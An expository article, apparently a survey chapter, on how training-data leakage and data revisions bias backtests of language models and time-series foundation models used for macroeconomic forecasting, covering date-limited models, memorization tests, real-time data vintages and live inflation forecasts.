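In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a model called ChronoGPT on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. They then continued training it on one year of text at a time, starting with 2000, and saved a copy after each year's text. This produced 26 checkpoints, one trained on text through each year from 1999 to 2024. An early version had 124 million parameters, and a later one has about 1.55 billion.

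Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, instead trained a new model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each of the twelve models has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, which required roughly 2,000 hours on a single high-end processor. This takes more computation than continuing from the previous year's model, but it makes the models easier to compare because they all have about the same amount of training. ChronoGPT's later checkpoints have more training than its earlier ones, as well as more recent knowledge. Yan and colleagues dated web pages by when a crawler downloaded them, so a page dated 2015 may have been written much earlier but not later.

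An earlier attempt, Suproteem Sarkar's StoriesLM (2024), adds one year of news to the training text at a time, starting in 1900. The last version is trained on news through 1963 and has 110 million parameters, according to He and colleagues. Time Machine GPT, also from 2024, is another series of models with fixed training cutoff dates.

After this kind of training, a model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on example questions and answers, but most existing examples come from people who know about later events or from recent models trained on text about them. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 screen a large collection of examples and kept only those it classified with high confidence as free of knowledge from after 1999. Yan and colleagues had a recent model write questions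 and answers from each year's documents. A script then rejected any pair containing words that were not in the source document, apart from common connecting words.

He and colleagues checked for leaks by asking each checkpoint to complete a list of US presidents. No checkpoint correctly named the winner of an election after its cut-off. This test would catch a serious leak, but the checkpoints got 16 of 83 answers wrong for elections their training text covered, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the text contained nothing about the result.

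### Small models and what they can't do

Chronologically consistent models are far smaller than the models most people would want to test. ChronoGPT was trained on about 70 billion tokens. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary open model of similar size, was trained on 2.2 trillion, about 31 times as many. An automatic judge comparing the two models' answers chose ChronoGPT's only 13 to 17 percent of the time.

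Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) produced the largest series so far in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 checkpoint averaged 58 percent on seven standard tests of reasoning and language, compared with 49 percent for ChronoGPT and 69 percent for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about the same number of parameters as the checkpoint. On a set of easy science questions, the checkpoint scored 54 percent and Gemma scored 82 percent. Given these differences, the paper's conclusion that researchers have to give up "very little" performance to avoid look-ahead bias seems too optimistic.

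In tests by Yan and colleagues, the 2024 versions of all three series scored between 23 and 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion parameters did hardly better, which suggests that the low scores are due to the models' small size and not the date limit. A poor inflation forecast from one of these models would therefore be weak evidence of what a frontier model could do without leakage.

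He and colleagues therefore describe ChronoGPT's accuracy as a conservative lower bound. In one of their tests, a trading strategy based on its analysis of news had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for the best of the larger models. They infer that at least 54 percent of the predictability remains without leakage. The other 46 percent could come from leakage, the larger model's better language processing, or both.

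Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of this ambiguity. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate 61,290 daily sets of company headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share price. When each year's headlines went to the previous year's model, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When all headlines went to the 2024 model, the difference in returns was 0.330 points, about a sixth more. The extra information in the 2024 model's ratings was highly statistically significant (t = 10.65). Macroeconomists would have only a few dozen quarters of data in which to detect a similar effect.

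### Federal Reserve documents and the memory of GDP

For *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar collected 429 statements and minutes that the Fed's rate-setting committee released between February 2000 and January 2026. The collection initially leaked later information because some files dated minutes 3 to 66 days before their publication. The researchers removed those files.

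The leak-free model was ChronoGPT, with each document processed by the checkpoint whose training text ended the year before. The comparison models were fixed ChronoGPT checkpoints that processed every document, and seven ordinary open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Before using any documents, the researchers tested what the models remembered. They gave each model only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of GDP growth had been above or below 2 percent. The score was the probability that the model assigned to "above" relative to "below". They summarized the 100 scores with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter has a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Suppose two strong quarters score 0.9 and 0.4 and two weak ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The strong quarter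 has the higher score in three of the four possible strong-weak pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect recall gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Models that could not have known the answers still scored above 0.5, so an AUC above 0.5 does not by itself show that a model remembers them. Strong growth was more common in some periods than in others, and a model that leans toward "above" for those dates gets a high AUC without remembering anything. Arunkumar and colleagues put the highest AUC of such models at 0.64, but that figure comes from the 2011 checkpoint over all 100 quarters, 47 of which its training text could have covered. On the other 53, its AUC was 0.59. The 2015 and 2019 checkpoints scored 0.66 and 0.70 on the quarters after their cut-offs, of which there were only 37 and 21. These three scores are all above 0.5, so the argument against using 0.5 as the baseline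 does not depend on the 47 quarters.

The seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, compared with 0.48 for the routed ChronoGPT. Six of the seven differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the routed model is easy to beat because it mixes answers from many checkpoints, whose scores may not be on the same scale. The single 2024 ChronoGPT checkpoint scored 0.64, and none of the ordinary models was significantly better than that after correction. This checkpoint's training text also covered nearly all of the outcomes, so the comparison can only test whether the ordinary models memorized more of them than a small model did, not whether they memorized any.

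The models' recall was also fairly coarse. They could tell years of strong growth from years of weak growth, but the test could not establish that they distinguished quarters within a year. A similar question, about whether the Fed had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, was useless because DatedGPT scored 0.79 on it even when routed to models that could not have known the answer. The researchers don't know why it scored that high.

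The training text of OLMo-2, one of the ordinary models, can be searched. A search for distinctive 14-word passages from the Fed's documents found matches for 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 but for none released from 2023 onwards. The last matching document was from November 2, 2022, although the model's developers give December 2023 as the cut-off.

### Whether the memory improved the forecasts

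Arunkumar and colleagues then built a nowcasting model for US GDP growth and CPI inflation. At the end of each month, it takes eleven economic indicators as they stood at the time, fills in missing months, reduces the indicators to three common factors, and uses these in a regression to predict the current quarter's growth. They compared 150 nowcasts, three per quarter, with the first release for 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, excluding the second and third quarters of 2020.

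To add information from text, the researchers had a language model answer five questions about the latest Fed document, such as whether it described the risk of rising inflation as high or low. They asked each question in three wordings and set its score to zero if the answers pointed in different directions. They then added the five scores to the regression alongside the indicators. If leakage matters, a model with later knowledge should produce more useful scores than the routed ChronoGPT.

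| Text scores from | AUC on the GDP question | RMSE of GDP nowcasts | RMSE compared with routed ChronoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | – | 1.913 | 2.5% lower |
| ChronoGPT, routed | 0.48 | 1.962 | – |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 | 0.64 | 1.951 | 0.6% lower |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 | 0.64 | 1.895 | 3.4% lower |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 1.935 | 1.4% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 1.895 | 3.4% lower |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 1.963 | 0.1% higher |
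| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 1.914 | 2.4% lower |

Later knowledge reduced RMSE by at most 3.4 percent, and some models with later knowledge did slightly worse than the routed model. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the test could reliably detect only RMSE reductions of at least 8.8 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model, equivalent to MSE reductions of about 17 to 24 percent.

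The small gains also depended on single years. Without 2021, every model trained on later text did worse than the routed ChronoGPT. The 2011 checkpoint, whose training text predates all of the outcomes, also lost its advantage without 2021, so the routed model probably just forecast that year poorly. For inflation, training on later text improved forecasts by at most 0.9 percent, and two of the ordinary models were about 4 percent worse than the routed one.

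The text itself did not reliably improve the forecasts either. Scores from Qwen2.5-14B lowered the RMSE for GDP by 0.9 percent compared with no text (p = 0.047), but this was one of 26 such tests. After Holm's correction for multiple testing, the smallest p-value was 1.00. Adding text scores to the SPF and two Federal Reserve nowcasts also produced no reliable improvement, with a smallest corrected p-value of 0.99 in 48 tests.

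This is a weak test of whether leakage matters, partly because the sample is small. The GDP nowcasting model was also no better than the average of past growth rates, which had an RMSE of 1.890. It was less accurate than the SPF median (1.748), even though two of its three monthly forecast origins fell after the SPF's deadline. In addition, knowledge of later outcomes could affect the forecast only through five scores for one document. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici asked PaLM for the inflation rate itself, so memorized outcomes could affect its answer much more directly.

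The study makes a very large leakage effect unlikely in this setting. Leakage big enough to explain all of PaLM's advantage over the SPF would have lowered its RMSE by about 27 percent, roughly twice the smallest reduction this test could detect. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that researchers should test memory directly, against models whose training data can't have included the answers, because comparisons of forecast accuracy have too little data.

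### Numerical models and their training data

Leakage is also a problem for time-series foundation models. The main test in the August 2026 revision of *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* covers 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019, with forecasts up to twelve months ahead.

The strongest econometric benchmarks were a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR). A vector autoregression predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables. With 120 variables and six months of history, each equation has 721 coefficients, and the first forecasts were based on only 300 months of data. The Bayesian version makes estimation workable by pulling the coefficients toward simple default values unless the data strongly support other values.

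The study reports RMSEs relative to a simple autoregression, and the table gives their squares, the relative MSEs. Chronos comes from Amazon, Moirai from Salesforce and TimesFM from Google.

| Model | Median series, 1 month ahead | Median series, 12 months ahead | Worst series, 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Factor model | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Chronos | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
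| Moirai (large) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| TimesFM | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Chronos-2 (2025) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| Moirai 2.0 (2025) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

For a typical series, none of the methods improved much on the autoregression, and a year ahead the improvement almost disappeared. The first versions of Moirai and TimesFM also failed badly on some series. A smaller model, Lag-Llama, had an RMSE more than seven times the autoregression's in its worst case. The newer versions did better, and Chronos-2 had the lowest median at both horizons.

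The researchers had TimesFM forecast the BVAR's errors and added these predicted errors to the BVAR's forecast. At one month, the combined forecast had a worst relative MSE of 1.32, compared with 2.20 for TimesFM alone, but its median (0.96) was still slightly higher than the factor model's.

These results cover years before any of the foundation models existed. Moirai, Lag-Llama and IBM's TTM are known to have trained on much of the test database, and the others may have trained on related series. To see how much this hindsight could matter, the researchers estimated the econometric models once on all the data up to 2022 and then used them to "forecast" the earlier years. Both econometric models became far more accurate and clearly beat the foundation models.

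That experiment probably exaggerates the problem. A BVAR estimated on these 120 series alone fits them very closely, while Moirai's 27 billion training observations come mostly from other fields, such as energy and transport, so any one economic series has little weight. But the experiment still shows that a comparison that finds near-equal accuracy is unfair when only one side may have trained on the outcomes.

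### MACROCAST

The same three economists designed *MACROCAST* (2026) to avoid this problem. It is a foundation model with about one million parameters, compared with Chronos-2's 120 million. They first trained it on roughly ten million artificial series, generated by formulas for trends, cycles, sudden jumps, isolated spikes and movements that return to an average. This stage uses no real data, so the model can't memorize any outcomes from it. The training took 28 hours on one processor, and they had to do it only once.

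A model with this training has learned general patterns but nothing specific to economic data. For every month in the test, the researchers therefore repeated a second stage:

1. They took the database as it stood in that month, before later revisions.
2. They fitted several standard econometric models to it, including BVARs and a factor model.
3. They used these models to simulate artificial economies, and created more by cutting the real data into blocks of several years and joining the blocks in random order. This gave 2,100 data sets of 400 months each.
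4. They trained the model further on random excerpts from these data sets, which took about nine minutes.

The test ran from August 1999 to December 2024 and covered 123 series, but excluded forecasts for the first half of 2020. MACROCAST was more accurate than the autoregression for about 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon. The table again gives relative MSEs.

| Variable | MACROCAST, 1 month | Chronos-2, 1 month | BVAR, 1 month | MACROCAST, 12 months | Chronos-2, 12 months | BVAR, 12 months |
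|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all series | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Payroll employment | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.74 | 0.76 | 2.42 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.27 |

MACROCAST, which had no access to later data, therefore matched a much larger model that may have had it. It also rarely did much worse than the autoregression. At one month ahead, its RMSE was more than 10 percent higher for only about 1 percent of the series. The typical gain was small, however. For the median price series, the relative MSE was 0.93 at one month and practically 1 at twelve. The main exception was payroll employment, where MACROCAST cut the squared error by nearly half at one month.

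Chronos-2 did much better than MACROCAST on housing, with a median relative MSE of 0.58 at twelve months compared with 0.85. This could be leakage, since Amazon trained Chronos-2 after the housing collapse of 2007 to 2009. Its larger size and more varied training data could also explain the difference, and the test can't separate these explanations.

MACROCAST's advantage came mostly from recessions and crises. It forecast the federal funds rate much more accurately than the autoregression when the Fed cut rates in 2008 and 2009, but much less accurately when the Fed raised them in 2022 and 2023. The design also contains some human hindsight, because economists who had lived through these episodes chose to include sudden breaks and shifts in volatility in the artificial series.

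The study does not compare MACROCAST with professional forecasts or, for the federal funds rate, with futures prices. MACROCAST forecast that rate more accurately than an autoregression did, but this doesn't show that it could forecast the rate more accurately than futures prices do.

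## Data revisions and publication dates

Later information can also enter a backtest through the economic data in the prompt, even when the model's training text ends before the forecast date. Statistical agencies revise many series for years after first publishing them, and most databases show only the newest figures. A researcher who downloads today's data to recreate a forecast from 2022 therefore gives the model revised figures that no one had in 2022.

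### What changes after the first release

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first figure for US GDP, the advance estimate, before it has all the source data, and fills the gaps with projections. It publishes a second and a third estimate at monthly intervals, and every autumn it re-estimates roughly the last five years. For the September 2026 update, BEA (2026) planned to add tax statistics and new survey data, and to replace the price index it used for software.

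BEA also occasionally changes a definition. In October 1999 it began counting business software as an investment instead of an office expense, as Croushore and Stark explain in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (2000). The revisions published that month raised estimated average growth over the previous two decades.

| Series | Changes after the first release |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | Second and third estimates, annual updates, occasional new definitions |
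| Payroll employment | Two monthly revisions as more employers reply, then a yearly correction to a nearly complete count of jobs |
| PCE price index | Changes along with GDP |
| CPI, seasonally adjusted | Yearly re-estimation of the seasonal factors, which affects up to five years of figures |
| CPI, unadjusted | Normally none |
| Unemployment rate | Yearly re-estimation of the seasonal factors, usually worth 0.1 points or less |
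| Treasury yields, Fed policy rate | None |

Seasonal revisions matter much less for year-over-year inflation than for monthly inflation. For example, the seasonal factor for March barely differs from the factor for the previous March, so the two nearly cancel. BEA can still revise its PCE inflation estimates quickly, however, as it did for the second quarter of 2026, when it raised its estimate from an annual rate of 5.1 percent to 5.3 percent within a month.

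GDP revisions are often large. Croushore and Stark compared BEA's advance estimates of quarterly growth from 1965 to 1999 with the latest figures they had. A little under three quarters of the annualized rates had changed by at least half a percentage point. Estimated growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2 percent at first, 9.6 percent after a revision in late 1980, 5.6 percent by early 1986 and 5.0 percent in 2000. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent one month after the advance estimate.

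### How a revision can change the winner

In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel predicted growth of 2.6 percent for that quarter. Suppose a language model had predicted 2.0 percent. BEA's first estimate was 2.0 percent, which it lowered to 1.6 percent and then raised to 2.1 percent in June. The annual update, in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), raised the estimate again to 2.5 percent.

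| Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 | Growth | SPF squared error | Model squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Second | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Third | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Annual update, September 30 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The model has a perfect score on the first release, but its squared error is 25 times the SPF's on the latest figure. If y is the outcome, b the benchmark forecast and m the model's forecast, the model's advantage is

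(y − b)² − (y − m)² = (m − b)(2y − m − b)

Suppose a model forecasts 2.0 percent, the professional forecast is 2.6 percent, and the outcome is first published as 2.0 percent. The model's advantage, measured as the professional forecast's squared error minus the model's, is 0.36. A revision of size r changes this advantage by 2r(m − b), where m is the model's forecast and b is the professional forecast. If the outcome is revised up to 2.5 percent, the advantage changes by 2 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.6 and becomes −0.24. The advantage changes sign when the outcome crosses the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 2.3 percent here.

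Over many quarters, upward and downward revisions tend to cancel out unless they are related to the gap between the two forecasts. If most revisions are upward and the model is usually more pessimistic than the SPF, scoring against later figures will systematically favor the SPF.

### Databases of old figures

To avoid giving a model revised data, researchers need vintages, which are copies of a series as it stood on particular dates. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) introduced the standard collection for the United States. The Philadelphia Fed assembled it over about seven years, mostly by typing figures from old printed publications into spreadsheets. It has one vintage per quarter from November 1965 onwards, dated to the middle of February, May, August or November. When Croushore and Stark were unsure whether a figure was already public on one of these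 dates, they left it out of that vintage.

The Philadelphia Fed now updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* monthly and provides separate files of first, second and third releases. The mid-quarter snapshots only roughly match the SPF's deadlines. For example, a snapshot from February 15 may contain January's CPI, which the panelists usually didn't have when they answered.

ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers many more series. Users can retrieve a series as it stood on a chosen day and look up when each figure came out.

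Growth rates should come from two levels in the same vintage. Dividing a level from one vintage by a level from another mixes actual growth with changes in definition or base year. Such a mistake may explain the impossible PCE inflation figure in Hansen and colleagues' results.

### What the model sees and what it has to predict

Researchers have to choose a data vintage twice, once for the prompt and once for the outcomes used to score the forecast. The prompt should include only figures that were public at the forecast origin. On August 15, 2026, the published growth rates for the first two quarters of the year were 2.1 and 1.5 percent. In early December, a database would show 2.5 and 2.2 percent. A prompt with the December figures would show a stronger economy than the data SPF panelists had in August.

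It is less clear which data release forecasts should be scored against. The first release arrives soon, never changes, and uses definitions that forecasters knew when they answered. Forecasters in 1998 could not have been expected to allow for BEA's later decision to count software as investment. But the first release, BEA's advance estimate, relies partly on projections for missing data, so scoring against it also rewards guessing what BEA will project.

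A fixed later release, such as the third estimate, contains more actual data and treats most quarters alike. But the third estimate for the second quarter of 2026 came out with the annual update, and estimated growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. The first quarter's third estimate had come out three months before that update.

The latest data are the best account of what happened, which matters most to policymakers. But they combine quarters that BEA has revised many times with quarters it has revised once, and a study's results can change whenever someone downloads the data again.

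The first release is the best main outcome for a comparison with the SPF because it is closest to what the panelists were trying to predict. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with a fixed later release. If the winner changes, the evidence of a difference in skill is weak. Researchers should also check how each data file defines "actual" values. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) scored forecasts against outcomes that the Philadelphia Fed supplies for the SPF. For GDP these are first releases, but for CPI and unemployment they are the figures available in the middle of the next quarter, which may already include a revision.

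### Late and missing figures

A vintage ends at a different point for each series. On December 5, 2026, for example, the unemployment rate was available through November, the CPI through October, GDP through the third quarter and Treasury yields through the previous day. Economists call this a ragged edge. A prompt should show each series up to its last published figure, with publication dates, and state that the next figure is not yet available. Cutting every series back to the last month they all cover would discard information that human forecasters had, and filling the gaps with figures published later would be leakage.

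The usual publication schedule doesn't reliably show which data were available on a given date. GlobeSt's *With key government data delayed the economy loses its compass* (2025) describes how dozens of economic reports stopped during the US government shutdown in autumn 2025. The table shows how far this moved the ragged edge, the differing dates at which the available data series end.

| Series | Latest figure public on November 15, 2025 | Latest figure on the normal schedule |
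|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | August | October |
| CPI | September | October |
| GDP | Second quarter | Third quarter |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the September CPI on October 24 only as an exception, because it was needed to calculate social security payments, according to MNI's *US Macro Review* (2025). The Bureau did not conduct its household survey for October, so no unemployment rate exists for that month. It also collected no October prices. According to Harrison and Cooper's *U.S. CPI Preview* (2025), there was no overall CPI for October, and the November release gave the price change over two months. MNI's *US Inflation Insight* (2025) warned that collecting prices late in November could have exaggerated the effect of Black Friday discounts.

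When an official figure doesn't exist, a test should drop that outcome for both the model and the benchmark, under a rule set in advance. Replacing the missing figure with the average of the months before and after it would score forecasts against a number that no one published. If the model and the benchmark each forecast October and November separately, a researcher can still combine each one's two forecasts and compare the result with the two-month change, which gives one observation instead of two.

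Quarterly averages are harder. The SPF's measure of fourth-quarter inflation gives full weight to October's price rise and two-thirds weight to November's, but the official data contain only the combined rise for the two months. A combined rise of 0.2 percent would add 0.20 points to quarterly inflation if it all came in October, but 0.13 points if it all came in November. At an annual rate, the difference is almost 0.3 points, which could easily determine which of two good nowcasts was closer.

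The shutdown also made "first release" ambiguous. For GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025, BEA published a single initial estimate of 4.3 percent that combined the methods of the usual advance and second estimates, so forecasters were scored against a figure based on fuller data than usual. An updated estimate of 4.4 percent then took the place of the third estimate, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026). A scoring rule that uses "the third estimate" can't be applied to this quarter, but one that uses the figure available four months after the quarter ends still can.

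Delays can also make a comparison unfair, because researchers can rerun a model before the figure is published but can't rerun the survey. Both sets of forecasts should stay fixed at their original dates. Delays may also weaken the survey. The Philadelphia Fed (2025) ran a smaller survey of 21 forecasters, which closed on December 5, 2025, and asked them to estimate the missing historical values. Many did not, so some median growth rates are based on only a few answers.

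### What Claude remembers about old data

Even when the prompt contains only the correct data vintage, a model may have memorized later figures during training. Crane and colleagues studied this memorization in Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model with a training cut-off of April 2024. The model had no web search, and the prompts contained no economic data. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Repetition would have been needed even at a temperature of zero, where the first 50 characters of two answers to the same question matched only 42 percent of the time.

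Claude was first asked for fully revised quarterly statistics. The table shows the RMSE of its answers in percentage points. Inflation is year-over-year, and growth in GDP and industrial production is at an annual rate.

| Decade | Unemployment | CPI inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
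| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude recalled unemployment and recent inflation very well. It recalled the recessions and recoveries in GDP but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings. The larger errors for early decades may reflect less training text, but the economy was also more volatile then, which would make imprecise recall less accurate. Errors for most variables roughly doubled over the year before the training cut-off. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found much better recall of GDP in GPT-4o, so the results probably depend on the model and the prompt.

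### Mixing first releases with revisions

When the researchers asked for the first release of GDP growth instead, Claude's RMSE for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55. News reports mostly discuss first releases, so the training text may contain more about them. But Claude did not keep the two figures apart. Crane and colleagues modeled its answers for 1980 to 2019 as a weighted average of the first release and the fully revised figure:

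| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised figure | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Suppose growth was 2 percent in the first release and 3 percent after revision. With these weights, Claude would answer about 2.3 percent when asked for the first release and 2.6 percent when asked for the revised figure. Changing the request moves the answer by only a quarter of the gap between the first release and the revised figure.

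This doesn't prove that Claude had memorized both numbers. Both are imperfect measures of the same quarter's growth, so a vague memory of how strong the economy was would correlate with both. Either way, a model asked to recall what forecasters knew at the time can't be relied on to give the figure they had.

### Mixing neighboring quarters

Claude's GDP series was much smoother than the real one, as if it were averaging each quarter with its neighbors. An average that includes the next quarter would be leakage. To test for this, Crane and colleagues asked for the first release for a quarter t and told Claude not to use data for any later quarter. They then calculated two errors:

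recall error = actual growth in t − Claude's answer for t

surprise = actual growth in t+1 − SPF forecast for t+1, made in t

If Claude follows the instruction, its recall error should be unrelated to the next quarter's surprise. But if its answer is, for example, a weighted average with 50% weight on growth in the current quarter and 25% on growth in each adjacent quarter, an extra point of growth in the next quarter raises the answer by 0.25 points and lowers the recall error by the same amount.

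A simple regression showed no relationship. After controlling for the SPF forecast and for growth in quarter t and the two quarters before it, the coefficient on the surprise was −0.27 for 1960 to 1989 and −0.16 for 1990 to 2024 without 2020, both highly significant. In the later period, an unexpected extra point of growth in the next quarter was therefore associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter. Over the whole period, including the pandemic, the coefficient was close to zero even with the controls.

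The test assumes that SPF forecasts are rational, meaning they use all available information, but earlier research has shown that this isn't strictly true. Crane and colleagues argue that even if a model had better insight than the SPF, that insight would be unlikely to distort its recall of the current quarter when it could instead remove a predictable error.

That argument is reasonable, but it also overlooks a difference in timing. SPF panelists answer around the middle of quarter t, while Claude was allowed to use data from the whole quarter. Part of the surprise may therefore come from events in the second half of quarter t. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

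Crane and colleagues also asked Claude to forecast one quarter ahead as if it were the middle of each quarter. For 1995 to 2019, its RMSEs were similar to the SPF's and often somewhat lower. They were only modestly higher than when Claude could use all the information from its training, although forecasting the next quarter should be much harder than recalling it. The researchers therefore don't treat the result as evidence of forecasting skill.

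### Misremembering release dates

To imitate a past forecaster, a model must also identify which figures were public at the time. For each day in a 60-week period starting on January 1, 2014, the researchers told Claude that it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month of data available for each of 13 economic indicators. They counted a day as a failure for an indicator if more than half of the ten answers named a month whose data were not yet public.

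No single indicator failed on more than 7 percent of days, but at least one failed on 20.2 percent of days. Most failures came just before a release. For example, the December jobs report came out on January 9, 2015, but Claude treated it as already published earlier that month, probably because it expected the report on January 2.

Claude more often named an old release when a newer one was out than named one that had not yet been published. In some answers, it said it was being "conservative". When the researchers told it that both mistakes were equally bad, its accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for the CPI, where it named unpublished figures more often.

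### Why the right vintage isn't enough

Listing the published figures and their release dates in the prompt should prevent many of these mistakes. In slides on the study, Crane and colleagues suggest that supplying data may make a model rely less on its vague memories, but they did not test this. The revised figure remains in the model's parameters even when the prompt supplies the old one.

The second quarter of 2022 shows how this could affect a forecast. In September 2024, BEA revised its estimate of growth in that quarter from −0.6 to +0.3 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US post pandemic economic growth revised higher in annual update* (2024). Before then, the data showed two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which many people treat as a recession. A backtest set in October 2022 would correctly put −0.6 percent in the prompt. But a model trained in 2025 may also have read that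 the economy grew that quarter, and might give the apparent recession less weight than forecasters did at the time.

Researchers could look for this by checking whether forecasts made with the correct vintage are correlated with revisions published after the forecast origin. They would have to allow for revisions that forecasters could have predicted from other data available at the time, such as national income or tax receipts.

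## Forecasts collected before the data are published

Live forecasts can't be contaminated by the outcome, because neither a model's training text nor a web page can contain a figure that no agency has published. They also remove the need to reconstruct old data vintages. But researchers have to wait for every outcome, so live studies are rare and short. The two most detailed cover the United States.

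### ChatGPT without current data

Alam and colleagues set up their test in April 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, the latest model available to them. From May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, a program sent it the same question every hour, changing only the date and time. The researchers averaged the answers within each month to get 14 monthly nowcasts and compared each with the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts from the same month. In October 2025 they put almost the same question to the model with pretend dates from January 2019 to April 2024.

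The table splits these backtests at April 2023, the earlier of the two training cut-offs OpenAI gave for the model. The last two columns show how often each nowcast moved in the wrong direction, for example rising in a month when inflation fell.

| Period | Months | ChatGPT MSE | Cleveland Fed MSE | Relative MSE | ChatGPT, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
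| Backtest, January 2019 to April 2023 | 52 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, May 2023 to April 2024 | 12 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 14 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The middle row is the most informative. The researchers generated its forecasts with the same prompt as those in the first row, and within the same two days, but the model had probably read few of the outcomes. The relative MSE was almost six times as high as in the first row, so the first row's better results depended on what was in the training text.

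ChatGPT's longer live forecasts barely changed from one to the next. Each new twelve-month path started at about the same level as the earlier ones and ran parallel to them, however much inflation had changed in the meantime. In the backtests before the cut-off, the model had predicted rising inflation in 2020, when inflation was low, and falling inflation from 2021 to 2023, when it was high.

The backtests also contain a clear case of leakage. When the pretend date was in May 2021, 17.5 percent of the answers put inflation in May 2022 at exactly 8.6 percent, although inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years. The actual seasonally adjusted rate was 8.5 percent, and the unadjusted rate, which most news reports quoted, was 8.6 percent.

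Averaging hides this kind of leakage. If 17.5 percent of the answers reproduce the outcome, the mean moves 17.5 percent of the way toward it, and its squared error falls by 32 percent. Researchers should therefore look at the individual answers as well as the average.

### How much missing data could explain

The live results are weaker evidence of ChatGPT's skill than they seem. If its training text ended in April 2023, its "nowcast" for May 2024 was a forecast 13 months ahead, and the one for June 2025 was 26 months ahead. The training text would have contained none of the twelve monthly price changes that make up each of those annual rates, while the Cleveland Fed had to estimate only the last one or two.

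If monthly errors are independent and similar in size, a forecaster who has to estimate twelve monthly changes will have an MSE 6 to 12 times that of an equally skilled forecaster who has to estimate only one or two. The live relative MSE of 7.3 is within that range, so missing data alone could explain it. The figure of 12.8 for the year after the model's cut-off is higher than expected, since its training data still covered some of the monthly changes at first, but it is based on only 12 months.

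Missing data would also explain why the long-term forecasts don't change, since a forecaster who learns nothing new from one month to the next has little reason to revise.

In a separate trial, Alam and colleagues searched Bing for their prompt and gave the model the top ten results, which did not reliably help. This result is weak evidence that the model couldn't use current data, because the paper gives no figures for the trial and a search for a paragraph of instructions may not find the latest CPI table. Putting the latest published figures directly in the prompt would have been a better test.

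The live prompt accidentally included one inflation figure, "Jan2024: 3.2%", as an example of the desired format. The researchers can't rule out that the model treated it as data. The backtests used a 2018 example, and switching to the 2024 one made no material difference there. The example may have mattered more in the live test, because the model had no newer data.

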